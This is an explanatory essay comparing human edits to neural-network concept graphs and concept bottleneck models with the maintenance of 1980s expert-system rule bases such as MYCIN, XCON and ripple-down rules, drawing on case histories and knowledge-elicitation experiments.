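# Human edits to a neural network's concept graph, compared with the rule bases of 1980s expert systems

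## Expert systems, concept graphs and what counts as an edit

An expert system is a program that reasons with if-then rules obtained from human specialists. The full set of rules is called its rule base. Researchers at Stanford University built some of the best-known early examples in the 1960s and 1970s, and in the 1980s companies began using the method for tasks such as diagnosing faults and configuring computers. Because people wrote the rules, others could read them, and when a program gave bad advice, someone could look for the faulty rule and change it.

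A neural network has no such rules. It is a large mathematical function whose numerical settings, called weights, are adjusted by a training procedure until the function gives the right answers on a set of examples. Nobody writes the weights, and reading them one by one explains very little, so researchers have looked for ways to describe what a network has learned in terms a person would use, such as "wheel" or "striped". Some methods draw these terms as a small graph, let a person change the graph, and carry the change back into the network. Expert systems likewise depended on people deciding what the program should rely on. Whether such changes reliably improve a network or introduce new errors has to be tested, and the long record of expert systems offers relevant evidence.

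### A rule from MYCIN

MYCIN, which a Stanford team began in the early 1970s, advised physicians on antibiotics for bacterial infections. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of the team's book, divides the program into two main parts: a knowledge base, mostly rules, and an inference engine, the general machinery that applied the rules to a patient.

Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* gives several of MYCIN's rules in English. One of them, RULE037, has four conditions: the organism's identity is not yet known for certain, its Gram stain (a laboratory dye that separates bacteria into two broad groups) is negative, it is rod-shaped, and it is aerobic. If all four hold, MYCIN concludes with a certainty factor of 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*. A certainty factor is a number between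 −1 and +1 that expresses how strongly the conclusion follows. If MYCIN cannot establish the conditions, it does not apply the rule.

The program worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules that could give the answer and checked their conditions. If it could not yet decide a condition, it looked up further rules that might, and it asked the physician about the rest. One rule's conclusion could be another rule's condition, so changing a single rule could alter advice several steps away. The original system had 200 rules, and by 1978 it had almost 500.

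RULE037 seems to have changed. In 1977 Edward Feigenbaum, who led the Stanford group, published a MYCIN explanation citing a rule 37 that reaches the same main conclusion at the same strength, but from different conditions. The later version requires the organism to be "facultative" (able to grow with or without oxygen) rather than aerobic, and the patient must not have caught the infection in hospital. It also adds a weak conclusion, at 0.1, in favour of a different bacterium. An edit like this changes only a few words and a number in the rule base, but it affects every later patient who fits the rule.

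### Experts, knowledge engineers and the bottleneck

The expert is the specialist whose knowledge goes into the program. The knowledge engineer questions the expert and writes the answers down as rules. Edward Shortliffe did much of this work on MYCIN with two Stanford physicians, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline. He quickly built a working prototype so that the physicians could see what followed from the rules they had stated at each meeting.

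*Knowledge Engineering*, another chapter of the MYCIN book, shows a user entering a new rule. The user types that if the organism is a gram negative rod, is anaerobic, came from the blood and probably entered through the gut, then it is probably a bacteroides, with a certainty of 9 out of 10. The program splits "gram negative rod" into two conditions, one for the stain and one for the shape, turns the 9 into a certainty factor of 0.9, and prints the rule for the user to approve.

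Choosing that number was harder than it looks. Some experts wanted to see the existing rules on the same subject, so they could place the new one between a stronger and a weaker piece of evidence. The MYCIN team had to qualify its assumption that the rules were independent enough for an expert to add one without looking at the others. Experts also sometimes needed to know how the program combined and applied the rules, which the team had assumed they could ignore.

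Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, called the acquisition of domain knowledge "the bottleneck problem" in building intelligent programs for practical use. In his group's experience, a program's ability came mainly from specialist knowledge and only secondarily from its method of reasoning. The method could be reused. PUFF, a program that diagnosed lung disorders, ran on a version of MYCIN with the rules about infections removed. The specialist knowledge still had to be supplied, and textbooks did not contain it. Feigenbaum wrote that the expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing", since much of this knowledge consisted of good guesses and habits of practice that the expert had never put into words.

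Engineers drew out such knowledge by working through many specific cases. PUFF's engineers and a lung physiologist derived 55 rules from 100 cases. The physiologist was sometimes surprised by gaps in what he had told them and by wrong diagnoses that followed logically from the rules. The work took under 50 hours of his time and under 20 person-weeks of the engineers', so Feigenbaum's "bottleneck" cannot have meant that every rule base was slow to write. A bottleneck is the step that limits the rest, and even with a better inference engine, the program could use only the knowledge that someone had managed to extract.

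Getting usable rules out of experts was slow, expensive and unreliable, a problem that came to be called the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. In *Automated Knowledge Acquisition for Expert Systems*, Vlaanderen (1990) traces it to mismatches between people and programs. Experts talking to one another leave most of what they know unsaid because the listener already knows it, but a program has to be given all of it. Experts also apply their knowledge without putting it into words, so the rules they state are partly a reconstruction. Vlaanderen adds that once companies began building expert systems to replace some of their specialists, they could no longer count on those specialists' enthusiasm. *Knowledge Acquisition*, a retrospective on the website of Tom Gruber, a computer scientist who worked on the problem as a graduate student in the 1980s, treats the bottleneck as the main reason expert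 systems never became ubiquitous.

One way around the difficulty of getting rules from experts was to let a program find them in data. Feigenbaum's group tried this early on with Meta-DENDRAL, which inferred rules of chemical analysis from recorded measurements. Neural networks go much further, since they learn from examples and need no stated rules. Asking a person to edit what a network has learned brings the expert back in, and may also bring back some of the old difficulty, because a person may recognise a wrong cue at once and still be unable to say which cues would be right.

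### Brittleness

The other standard complaint about expert systems was that they were brittle. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) used the word to mean that the programs were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had planned and usually did not recognise their own limits. For example, if a physician told MYCIN that a patient had the cholera bacterium in his intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of fluid loss long before the course ended. MYCIN did not represent death or what an illness does to the body. McCarthy allowed that a physician would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea as well.

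Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) give part of an explanation in *Expert Systems*. Programs like MYCIN linked symptoms to diseases through short chains of rules, with no model of how a disease produces its symptoms, and the rules often did not specify the limits of the knowledge behind them. A rule applies whenever its conditions match, even in a case that a specialist would usually recognize as outside their expertise.

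Neural networks can also be called brittle, if brittleness means abrupt failure on cases that the rules or the training data did not cover. A network can learn to depend on something that happened to be present in nearly all its training examples, and fail when that thing is absent, although there is no missing rule to point to.

### Describing a network in concepts

In this field, a concept is a property that a person can name and that a model detects or is said to use. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) lists the usual kinds for images: scene (rainy), whole object (person), part (leg), material (wooden), texture (striped) and colour (green).

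Each layer of a network turns an image into a long list of numbers, which researchers can treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. To connect a word such as "striped" to the network, they collect images with and without stripes and look for the direction in that space that best separates the two groups. How far a new image lies along that direction measures how strongly the layer represents stripes in the image. Other methods group similar image patches without using labels, and a person then identifies what each group shows.

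A concept bottleneck model builds the concepts in from the start. It is a network that first predicts named concepts and then predicts the answer from them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write it as

ŷ = f(g(x))

where x is the input, g turns the input into concept values, and f turns those values into the predicted answer ŷ. In their medical example x is an x-ray of a knee, g(x) is a list of ten graded findings such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and ŷ is the severity of arthritis. In their other example the concepts are 112 yes-or-no attributes of a bird, such as the colour of its wings, and the answer is one of 200 species. The important feature is that f receives nothing except the concept values. Whatever the model uses from the image has to pass through them.

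How closely a value matches its name depends partly on training. One can train g and f separately, with f learning from the true concept values supplied by human annotators, or train them together, minimising the error on the answer plus λ times the error on the concepts. Joint training lets the model adjust its version of each concept to improve the answer, and a smaller λ gives it more freedom to do so. At λ = 0 it is an ordinary network, and an internal value labelled "bone spur" need not correspond to bone spurs. Anyone editing such a model therefore needs to know how it was trained.

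*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) describes a way to add concepts to a network after training. The method finds a direction in the network for each concept, then fits a simple predictor that multiplies each concept's value by a weight and adds up the results. The fitting procedure favours predictors in which most weights are zero, which leaves few enough for a person to read. In one of the paper's examples, the concepts behind the class "rose" include flower, thorns and red.

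In a concept graph, the nodes are the concepts a model relies on and the edges are the relations between them. *A Graphical Framework for Knowledge Exchange between Humans and Neural Networks* draws one for each class of object that an image classifier recognises. The graph for "school bus" has four nodes, which are the kinds of image patch that most influence the network's decision that a picture shows a school bus. One is a wheel and another is background foliage. The edges record where the patches lie relative to one another and how strongly the decision depends on each pairing.

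Foliage is not part of a bus, and probably got into the graph because many of the school buses in the training photographs stood in front of trees. This is a spurious correlation, a pattern that holds in the training data but not where the model is used. The wheel is part of the bus, but ambulances and fire engines have wheels too, so it does little to distinguish a bus from them. Most people would delete the foliage without hesitation, but deciding whether to keep the wheel takes some knowledge of what else the network has to distinguish.

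The MYCIN team had also considered a graph, like the one in SCHOLAR, a program that stored facts about South American geography as a network of linked concepts. They found it hard to draw such a network for a subject as untidy as infectious disease, and they chose rules partly because Cohen and Axline could follow a chain of rules and criticise it. The MYCIN team would have had to draw the whole graph themselves, whereas the school-bus graph comes from a trained network and a person only has to correct it.

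### Case corrections and permanent edits

Suppose a concept bottleneck model scores the severity of arthritis as 1.0 × bone spur + 0.8 × narrowed joint. It detects both in one x-ray, so the score is 1.8. A radiologist sees that the spur is actually a flaw in the image and sets its value to zero, which lowers the score to 0.8. This case correction, called a test-time intervention in the literature, changes a concept's value for one input only. The model will make the same mistake on the next x-ray with the same kind of flaw.

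Now suppose the radiologist decides that the model relies too heavily on bone spurs in general, and lowers their weight from 1.0 to 0.5. The score for every later x-ray with a detected spur changes. This is a permanent edit, a change to a concept, edge or weight that makes the model treat all later inputs differently. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also distinguish between fixing one prediction and editing the model, and argue that an edit can do more good when the model has learned an unintended cue. A mistaken edit also does more harm than a mistaken fix to one prediction, because it affects later inputs too.

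Case corrections and permanent edits require different judgments from a person. To correct a case, the person decides what is in one picture. Koh and colleagues stress that this changes the model's predicted value for a concept and implies nothing about causes, so correcting the value of "swelling" can improve a prediction of arthritis even if swelling doesn't cause arthritis. To make a permanent edit, the person decides what the model should rely on in general, which is much closer to what knowledge engineers asked of their experts. Each kind of edit has a rough counterpart in a rule base.

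| Edit | In a rule base | In a concept model | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case correction | Change one answer during a consultation | Set "bone spur" to absent for one x-ray | One case |
| Node edit | Replace or remove a condition | Swap the foliage for another feature of the bus | All later cases |
| Edge edit | Change which conditions must hold together | Drop the link between a cheetah's body and the position of its tail | All later cases |
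| Weight edit | Change a certainty factor | Lower the weight on "bone spur" | All later cases |

Some concept edits are less direct than edits to an expert system's rules. When an engineer changed a rule in MYCIN, the program ran the changed rule. Editing a weight in a simple predictor over concepts is just as direct. But the school-bus graph is only a summary of the network, so further training has to carry an edit into the network's own weights. That training may carry over only part of the change, or alter other things. Some designs also let information bypass the concepts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe a hybrid version in which a second predictor, working directly from the network's internal numbers, makes up for whatever the concepts miss. Editing the concept weights doesn't change that second predictor.

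### Three tests of an edit

An edit can look right to everyone who reviews it and still make a model worse. Three tests help reviewers decide whether to trust an edit.

An edit should help on new cases of the kind it targets. If someone removes foliage from the school-bus graph, the edit should be tested on new pictures of school buses without trees behind them. The pictures that prompted the edit are weak evidence, since the editor chose the change with them in mind. A general test set may be little better if most of its buses also stand in front of trees, because foliage still helps identify them.

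An edit should also cause few collateral errors, meaning cases that the model got right before the edit and gets wrong after it. Overall accuracy can hide these. If an edit corrects 30 cases out of 1,000 and breaks 20 others, accuracy still rises by one percentage point. If those 20 all belong to one group of patients, the edit may be unacceptable despite the overall gain. The MYCIN engineers routinely did a version of this check. After changing rules, they re-ran old cases and took any new problems back to the expert.

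Finally, the edit should improve the network more than a control does. Knowledge engineers had less need of a control because changing one rule left the others as they were, so any difference in the system's advice came from that change. Edits to a network are often combined with extra training, which can improve the network by itself. A fair control is a second copy of the network that gets the same extra training on the same images, but not the edit. If there is no retraining, the control can be a random edit of the same size, such as removing a randomly chosen concept. If the random edit does as well, the improvement did not depend on what the person knew.

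## Records of rule bases edited over years of use

Some organisations ran expert systems for years and kept changing the rules. Their staff made thousands of permanent edits, knew the subject well, and had to work with the results. Two of these systems, R1 and GARVAN-ES1, are unusually well documented. R1 checked computer orders at Digital Equipment Corporation, and GARVAN-ES1 commented on thyroid tests at the Garvan Institute, a medical research centre in Sydney. Both became harder to change as they aged. In response, Digital designed a new language for its rules, and the people behind GARVAN-ES1 changed what they asked of the expert.

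### R1, later XCON, at Digital Equipment

Digital's customers chose the parts of a VAX computer from a long catalogue. Some orders contained incompatible parts and others lacked essential ones, so technical editors checked each order and wrote assembly instructions. Because the editors could not keep up, Digital and a group under John McDermott at Carnegie Mellon University started work in 1978 on a program to do the checking. It read an order, decided what to add or replace, and drew diagrams showing where the 90 or so components went. In *The Formative Years*, McDermott dates its regular use in Digital's factories from January 1980. The university called the program R1, but most later accounts use Digital's name for it, XCON.

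Digital had already failed three times to automate the job with conventional programs. Bobrow and colleagues attributed this partly to how hard such programs were to understand and change as people learned more about the task. Rules were supposed to be easier to understand and change. A typical rule had conditions such as "the program is fitting modules into a box" and "it has chosen which module to try next", and an action that switched the program to another subtask, such as checking for panel space. An engineer who edited a rule like this also changed which rules the program would consider next.

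The rule base grew from about 750 rules when Digital received it in 1980 to about 1,000 a year or so later, 2,500 by 1984 and 6,200 by 1987. Bobrow and colleagues (1986) give a figure of about 3,500, which was probably out of date by the time it appeared. Of the 2,500 added rules whose purpose they describe, slightly under 40 percent made major refinements to the program's knowledge and another 10 percent made minor ones. About 35 percent dealt with new types of computer, and about 15 percent gave the program extra tasks, such as laying out cables. So only about half of the growth went into doing the original job better, and a rising rule count alone is weak evidence of how many mistakes the engineers were repairing.

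Maintaining R1 took a lot of people. In *R1 And Beyond*, Polit, a Digital employee, describes how the company took the program over from Carnegie Mellon. Most members of Digital's maintenance group had no background in artificial intelligence, and none knew the language the rules were written in. They needed about a year and much help from the university before they could maintain the program themselves. The group had no time for a second program, a sales assistant named XSEL, so the company had to train more staff. Digital later set up a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system, and warned that a system nobody updated would soon be obsolete.

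Bobrow and colleagues estimate that turning the prototype into a product took over 50 person-years. By their account, the program gained about 2,800 rules, which works out to about one new rule per person per week. Each rule took less work than this rate suggests, because the same people also rewrote old rules, corrected the parts database and dealt with complaints.

The group sorted each reported problem into one of five kinds: a wrong description of a part, wrong knowledge about configuration, missing knowledge about configuration, a mistake in the order as entered, or a misunderstanding by the person who reported it. A named person was responsible for each of the first four. Only two of the five kinds called for editing the rules, so part of the group's skill was recognising when the rules were not at fault. Fixing the rules could mean redesigning a whole set of them because of how a new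 rule interacted with existing ones.

The early program made so many mistakes that Digital almost cancelled it three times. By 1986 it was configuring over 97 percent of the orders for VAX-11 machines, and Bobrow and colleagues report that its configurations were more accurate than before and much more consistent than those of the technical editors. The 97 percent figure measures the share of orders the program could handle, not the share it configured correctly or the number of errors a typical edit removed or introduced. The figures do show that a large company relied on a heavily edited rule base for years and found it worth the money.

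Soloway (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, reports that about half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed every year, or about twelve rules every working day. Wright (1993) cites an estimate from Digital that 40 to 50 percent of XCON's product knowledge changed each year. The two figures are close, and together they suggest that much of the editing kept the rules up to date with what Digital sold. A rule about a cabinet could be correct in January and wrong in June because Digital had replaced the cabinet. Such edits don't imply that the experts who supplied the original rules made mistakes, but they show that a good permanent edit can become a bad one without anyone changing it.

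By 1987 XCON still performed satisfactorily but was getting harder to change. According to Wright, the most serious drawback to emerge after the program went into service was the effort of keeping its rules up to date, consistent and valid. Automatic checkers can find some contradictions between rules, but a person still has to decide which rule is right. Digital developed a more structured rule language, RIME, and began rewriting XCON in it, partly to work out what kinds of knowledge the job involved. The engineers understood this less fully than the program's daily use suggested. They had kept adding rules that worked without understanding the whole system clearly, until that lack of understanding began to slow them down.

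### GARVAN-ES1 and reasons that depend on context

GARVAN-ES1 had the narrower job of adding comments to patients' thyroid test results to help family doctors interpret them. Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, notes that a 1986 review counted it among the first four medical expert systems to reach routine use anywhere, and that staff maintained it continuously from 1984 until at least 1989. It grew to about 650 rules covering 60 diagnoses. This rule base also became difficult to maintain, even though it was a tenth of XCON's size and the human body doesn't change every year as a product line does.

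Compton and Jansen concluded from the experience that experts never report how they reach a decision, whereas others blamed the bottleneck on experts' difficulty in putting their knowledge into words. When asked how they decided, experts justify the decision, and they fit the justification to the situation in which the question came up. The justification is accurate and sufficient in that situation, but problems arise when a knowledge engineer writes it down as a general rule.

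Suppose a pathologist decides that a patient has an underactive thyroid. A colleague who expected a normal result asks why, and the pathologist points to the raised level of TSH, the hormone that stimulates the thyroid. Another colleague asks whether the patient is already on thyroid tablets at too low a dose, and the pathologist answers that the patient isn't taking any. Both answers are correct, and each rules out the alternative the questioner had in mind. But if an engineer hears only the first and writes "if TSH is raised, report an underactive thyroid", the program will give the wrong comment for every patient whose tablets need adjusting. The pathologist made no mistake and held nothing back; the first answer left out tablets because nobody had asked about them.

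On this view, the engineer cannot solve the problem by interviewing the expert for longer, because the expert has no complete rule in mind. The missing conditions emerge only when a case requires them. *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, a later paper from the same line of research, describes experts as usually good at judging cases and poor at supplying knowledge in abstract form.

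Experts often leave out conditions that the case in front of them makes obvious, and anyone who asks a person to edit a concept graph should expect the same. Someone who looks at a misclassified photograph and says "ignore the trees" may be right about that photograph but may never have considered the pictures in which trees are a useful clue. This practical point does not depend on the stronger claim that experts *never* report how they reach a decision. The upkeep of one program cannot establish that claim, and controlled tests of experts' stated rules provide more direct evidence about it.

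### How ripple-down rules work

Compton's answer was to have experts correct individual cases instead of asking them for general rules. In a system of ripple-down rules, the expert reviews a real case and the program's conclusion. If the conclusion is wrong, the expert gives the right one and picks out the features of the case that justify it. The program turns these into a new rule and attaches it as an exception to the rule that went wrong. It also stores the case with the new rule as a "cornerstone case". In the purer versions of the method, nobody deletes or rewrites an old rule.

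Richards explains the procedure with an example about identifying animals. The program starts with a default rule that applies to every case and gives no conclusion. The first case is a frog, which croaks and breeds in water. The expert supplies the conclusion "frog" and gives croaking as the reason, which creates rule 1. The second case is a leopard, which has black spots, growls and suckles its young. Rule 1 does not apply because the leopard does not croak, so the expert adds a second rule for black spots.

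The next case is a toad. It croaks, has black spots and short back legs, and breeds in water. Rule 1 applies, so the program outputs "frog" without trying rule 2. The expert rejects "frog", enters "toad", and must then name a feature that distinguishes the toad from the frog stored with rule 1. The expert can use the short back legs, but not croaking or breeding in water, because the frog did both.

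| Rule | When the program tries it | Condition | Conclusion | Stored case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | Croaks | Frog | Croaks, breeds in water |
| 2 | If rule 1 does not apply | Black spots | Leopard | Black spots, growls, suckles young |
| 3 | If rule 1 applies | Short back legs | Toad | Croaks, black spots, short back legs, breeds in water |

To classify an animal, the program follows the rules down and gives the conclusion of the last one that applied. For the toad, that is now rule 3. The stored frog is not recorded as having short back legs, so it is still classified as a frog, and the program never reaches rule 3 for the stored leopard. If a panther came next, with black spots on a black coat, the expert would attach an exception to rule 2 in the same way. The panther rule would then mean "does not croak, has black spots, and is black", but the expert would only have to say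 "black", because the rule's position supplies the rest. The program therefore keeps the context that Compton and Jansen thought engineers were throwing away.

The method limits errors in other cases in two ways. The program tries Rule 3 only on animals that croak, so a mistake in the rule cannot change how it classifies leopards. The check against stored cases also keeps the new rule from undoing a decision that an expert has already had to correct. An edit to a weight in a concept model has neither protection unless someone adds it.

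This protection is incomplete. Suppose the program has been correctly classifying a species of frog with rather short back legs. Since it never got one wrong, no expert had to correct it, and no such frog is among the stored cases. Rule 3 therefore passes the check and misclassifies all of these frogs as toads until someone notices and adds another exception. Cornerstone cases record past failures, so they give the least protection to cases the program has always got right, which are the ones where a collateral error can occur. Storing a random sample of correctly handled cases as well would help fill this gap.

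Experts' first attempts at a rule tended to be too broad. Richards cites empirical and simulation studies in which an expert usually needed to see two or three cases before supplying a sufficiently precise rule. This fits Compton's account of why rules fail, and it is fairly encouraging, since the corrections eventually stopped. Early systems helped by listing the differences between the new case and the stored one, but many later systems dropped the list because it grew too long for experts to review.

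Later versions allow several conclusions for one case, so an animal can be both a toad and an amphibian. This requires fewer rules when the conclusions are independent, but the program can reach the same wrong conclusion through two rules. If one rule identifies frogs by their croak and another by their diet of flies, a toad that croaks and eats flies triggers both, and each rule needs its own exception. In commercial versions, the expert writes the exception once and the program adds it to the other rules.

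Richards describes another extension, developed by Beydoun and Hoffmann and tested on chess, that is closer to a concept graph. Experts also define intermediate concepts, each with its own small tree of ripple-down rules, and one concept can be a condition in the definition of another. An expert who corrects the definition of "has hair" may therefore change which animals the program counts as mammals, along with everything that depends on being a mammal. Beydoun and Hoffmann acknowledged that changing a single concept made it difficult to keep the whole rule base consistent, and Richards thinks the added structure made the method somewhat harder to maintain. A neural network whose concepts feed into one another would have the same problem. A concept bottleneck model that only adds up weighted concepts avoids it but can't express how concepts depend on each other.

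### PEIRS and the pathology laboratories

When researchers rebuilt GARVAN-ES1 with ripple-down rules, about 550 simpler rules replaced the original 650, and the researchers could add ten rules an hour instead of about two a day. PEIRS, which interpreted a wider range of laboratory tests from around 1990, was the first new system to use the method routinely. It gained over 950 rules in nine months, covering thyroid function, arterial blood gases and other groups of tests. A staff pathologist did all the maintenance during the normal working day and needed no programming skills. XCON's maintenance group had needed about a year to learn how to take over a rule base of similar size.

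Pacific Knowledge Systems then sold the method to other laboratories in a product named LabWizard. By Richards's account, 14 laboratories had used it to build about 100 rule bases, which had processed some 30 million patient reports. Compton's *Ripple Down Rules* describes one laboratory's experience with over 16,000 rules and six million reports. Adding a rule took a pathologist about a minute, and no longer when the rule base already had thousands. In one rule base that reached 3,000 rules over eight years, experts spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about 10 hours or less in each later year, which comes to at most about 100 hours in total, or about two minutes a rule.

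The roughly thousandfold difference between those two minutes and the person-week per rule at Digital overstates how much time ripple-down rules save. The two minutes exclude the time a pathologist has already spent reading the report, seeing that the comment is wrong and working out why, all of which is normal laboratory work. Choosing a comment for a report is also simpler than fitting 90 components into cabinets, where one decision restricts the next. It is more telling that the time per rule stayed flat as the pathologists' rule base grew, whereas XCON's engineers found each change harder as theirs did. The most likely reason is that a new exception can affect only the cases that reach it, so the person writing it need not think about the thousands of other rules.

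In *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition*, Compton, Peters and colleagues analysed years of activity logs from Pacific Knowledge Systems and found that experts kept adding knowledge throughout. New tests, changes in medical practice and unforeseen cases would each account for some of this. The logs are unusually good evidence because they record what people did rather than what they remembered, but they measure activity, such as the time taken to write a rule, and not whether the rule is right.

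None of these figures is an error rate. Richards mentions an independent survey that supported the reports' value to family doctors, and points out that the rule bases kept growing after the company began charging for each use. Customers evidently thought the comments were worth paying for, which is some indirect evidence of their quality. A pathologist also reviewed the reports and could catch an error caused by a bad edit before it reached a patient's doctor. The same proportion of bad edits would do more harm in a classifier that sorts images without review.

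Researchers in the group tried to find out which rules deserved trust. One system, by Edwards, counted how often each rule had supplied a conclusion and how often the pathologist had accepted it. A user could compare a rule's record with that of the whole system. Anyone who edits a neural network could keep a similar tally for each edit. It would show which edits deserve trust, which the counts of rules and minutes do not.

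To try to deal with brittleness, Edwards also had the program warn the pathologist when a case had features that had not occurred before with the program's conclusion. The warnings needed their own filters, for example to stop the program from checking the ovulation status of male patients. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* describes such warnings as a way of getting help with the occasional case beyond a program's competence, and concedes that fully verified systems were still a long way off.

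### Builders' accounts and a controlled trial

Most of this evidence comes from people with a stake in what they reported. McDermott led the group that created R1, Polit worked for Digital, and Judith Bachant, a co-author of the 1987 assessment of XCON, had earlier written about R1 with McDermott. *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, a 1989 retrospective covering ten years, is by members of the company's team. Compton helped to invent ripple-down rules and co-wrote the main reports of how well they worked. The builders were often frank, and their admissions of problems are stronger evidence than their reports of success. Digital, for example, had no commercial reason to publicise that its best-known expert system was becoming hard to change.

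Selection is a more serious problem. Only rule bases that survived for years could produce records of years of maintenance, and an organisation that gave up on one because every repair broke something else probably left no record at all. Boose and Gaines (1989), in *Knowledge Acquisition for Knowledge-Based Systems*, drew on a series of workshops they had organised and complained that case histories in the field lacked "variety, detail, and evaluation". More than twenty years later, Compton, Peters and colleagues still found little data on how experts used the tools for adding knowledge. XCON and the pathology systems therefore show that people can keep a rule base useful through years of editing, but not how often people who attempted it succeeded.

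They also had no control group. At Digital the rules, the parts database, the staff and the products all changed together, and nobody ran an unedited copy of XCON alongside the edited one to see how much the edits contributed.

A program named ACORN combined rules with probabilities to help senior nurses at Westminster Hospital in London decide what to do with patients who might have serious heart disease. Audits had found that the hospital was wrongly sending home 38 percent of the patients who came in with acute ischaemic heart disease, in which the heart muscle gets too little blood. In a randomised trial with 150 patients in 1987, the figure was 20 percent both among patients assessed with ACORN and in the control group. Without the control group, the program would have appeared to cause the drop from 38 percent. Staff may have applied what they learned from the program to the other patients,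 or taken more care because they knew someone was checking.

The trial also exposed significant problems with ACORN, and its developers revised it. After the change, the typical wait for a coronary care bed appeared to be 20 minutes shorter. This time the hospital had no control group, so the improvement may have come from the revision or from whatever had helped the control patients in 1987. The hospital stopped using the program in 1990.

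## Tests of the rules that experts stated

Maintenance records show that experts' rules needed a great deal of repair, but rarely show what was wrong with them. An expert may be unable to put some knowledge into words, as when a geologist recognises a rock at a glance. An expert may also state a false rule and ignore it at work. Or the rule may be true only under conditions that nobody mentioned, which is how Compton explained the trouble with GARVAN-ES1. A longer interview might bring out a missing condition, but it will not help with knowledge the expert can't put into words, and it may produce more false rules. Researchers tried other ways of questioning experts, and some measured the results.

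### Ways of asking

Most engineers began with an interview. In *Eliciting Expertise*, Shadbolt recommends a short list of set questions. The engineer asks "Why would you do that?" to turn a remark into a rule, and "Is that always the case?" to find the rule's limits. In one of his interviews, a geologist explains that coarse crystals mean a rock cooled slowly, deep underground. From this the engineer could at once write the rule that if the grain size is large, the rock is plutonic (formed at depth). But an interview captures only what the expert can put into words, and Shadbolt warns that experts often make a good decision and then give a spurious reason for it.

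In another method, called protocol analysis, experts think aloud while solving a real problem, and researchers then pick the rules out of the transcript. Experts remember more in their working context, but the method is tiring, covers few cases and can disrupt the skill itself, much as drivers get worse when they attend to every movement. In one recording, a geologist notes a coarse grain and some big crystals, says the specimen is Shap granite because everybody has seen Shap granite, and then goes on listing its minerals. A rule made from that list would not describe how the geologist recognised the rock, even if it described the rock correctly.

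Engineers could also work through past cases. In the critical decision method, which Gary Klein and his colleagues developed for fields such as firefighting, the expert recounts one real incident. The interviewer goes back over it three times. The first pass establishes the order of events, the second covers what the expert noticed at each decision, and the third covers what would have happened if some detail had been different. A session takes about two hours. Busy experts sometimes merge several incidents into one and get confused when asked for a timeline.

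Other methods give the expert an artificial task. In a card sort, a geologist sorted 18 cards, each with the name of a rock, into piles seven times, by grain size, colour, density and other properties. Each pile a rock was placed in gives one condition of the rule for that rock. The rule for andesite has seven conditions, several of them probably redundant. In "twenty questions", the engineer thinks of a problem and the expert asks for the facts, which shows what the expert looks for and in what order.

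In a repertory grid, a method from personality psychology, the expert takes three items, says how two are alike and differ from the third, and rates all the other items on that scale. An astronomer might say that Mercury and Venus are small and Jupiter is large, then rate the other planets by size. After seven such scales, the software in Shadbolt's example had grouped Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune together, though the astronomer had not named that group. It also produced a candidate rule that dense planets are hot, which fits the planets of our solar system but not the hot gas giants that orbit other stars. A method that finds patterns in an expert's answers can pick up spurious correlations, as a neural network can.

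Laddering is the method most similar to editing a concept graph. The engineer repeatedly asks the expert for examples of a concept, alternatives to it and the difference between two items, and draws the answers as a graph of named concepts joined by labelled links.

### What the comparisons found

*The experimental evaluation of knowledge acquisition techniques and methods* (Shadbolt, O'Hara and Crow, 1999) reviews a series of experiments from the late 1980s and early 1990s in which researchers at the University of Nottingham compared these methods. In several of the experiments, each participant did an interview or a thinking-aloud session, then a card sort or a laddering session. The researchers rewrote everything as if-then rules in plain English. They then divided the number of conditions in the rules by the minutes spent on the session and on writing it up.

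*The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques* (Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues, 1990) compared four combinations of methods, using eight experts on flint tools and eight on pottery. Thinking aloud was the least efficient method. Sorting and laddering did well, and tended to bring out knowledge that interviews and thinking aloud had missed. Only two experts in each field used each combination, so the finding rests partly on its agreement with the group's other experiments. Experts were often suspicious of the artificial tasks, but Shadbolt reports that an expert's opinion of a method did not predict how much knowledge it produced.

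Conditions per minute counts true and false conditions equally, and the Nottingham researchers had no higher authority who could check an expert's rules. They therefore ran some experiments with students, whose teachers could supply a complete answer. Together, 32 geology students covered the subject of igneous rocks well, but each student's rules covered only about 30 percent of it. The same students misidentified very few rocks while thinking aloud, so they were evidently using knowledge that they did not report.

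This is the most direct evidence that people leave out much of the knowledge they use. It doesn't prove that they couldn't state it, since they might have said more in further sessions. Students may also leave out more or less than experts would, because they know less but learned the textbook rules recently and have had less time to turn them into habit.

Burton and colleagues also asked the same questions of people who knew nothing about the subject, and these people produced plausible knowledge bases from common sense alone. The plausibility of a rule base is therefore weak evidence that it contains an expert's knowledge.

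Some of the loss happened after the expert had finished talking, when engineers turned the transcripts into rules. In *Comparing knowledge elicitation techniques*, Schweickert, Burton and colleagues (1987) had two knowledge engineers separately extract rules from the same transcripts of an expert on industrial lighting. The engineers only partly agreed on the rules and settled their differences by discussion. The expert then received the agreed rules by post and accepted, rejected or changed each one. She accepted about the same proportion of rules whichever elicitation method had produced them.

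Shadbolt and colleagues describe a later experiment that measured the engineers' share of the problem. Twenty-nine knowledge engineers each had three hours to turn two transcripts of medical interviews, with a doctor's comments, into a knowledge base. The eleven who worked without guidance identified, on average, 75 percent of the 20 diseases and 41 percent of the pieces of knowledge on a reference list. The nine who had a detailed model of how doctors diagnose averaged 55 and 34 percent, and the nine who had a more general scheme for classifying knowledge averaged 50 and 28 percent.

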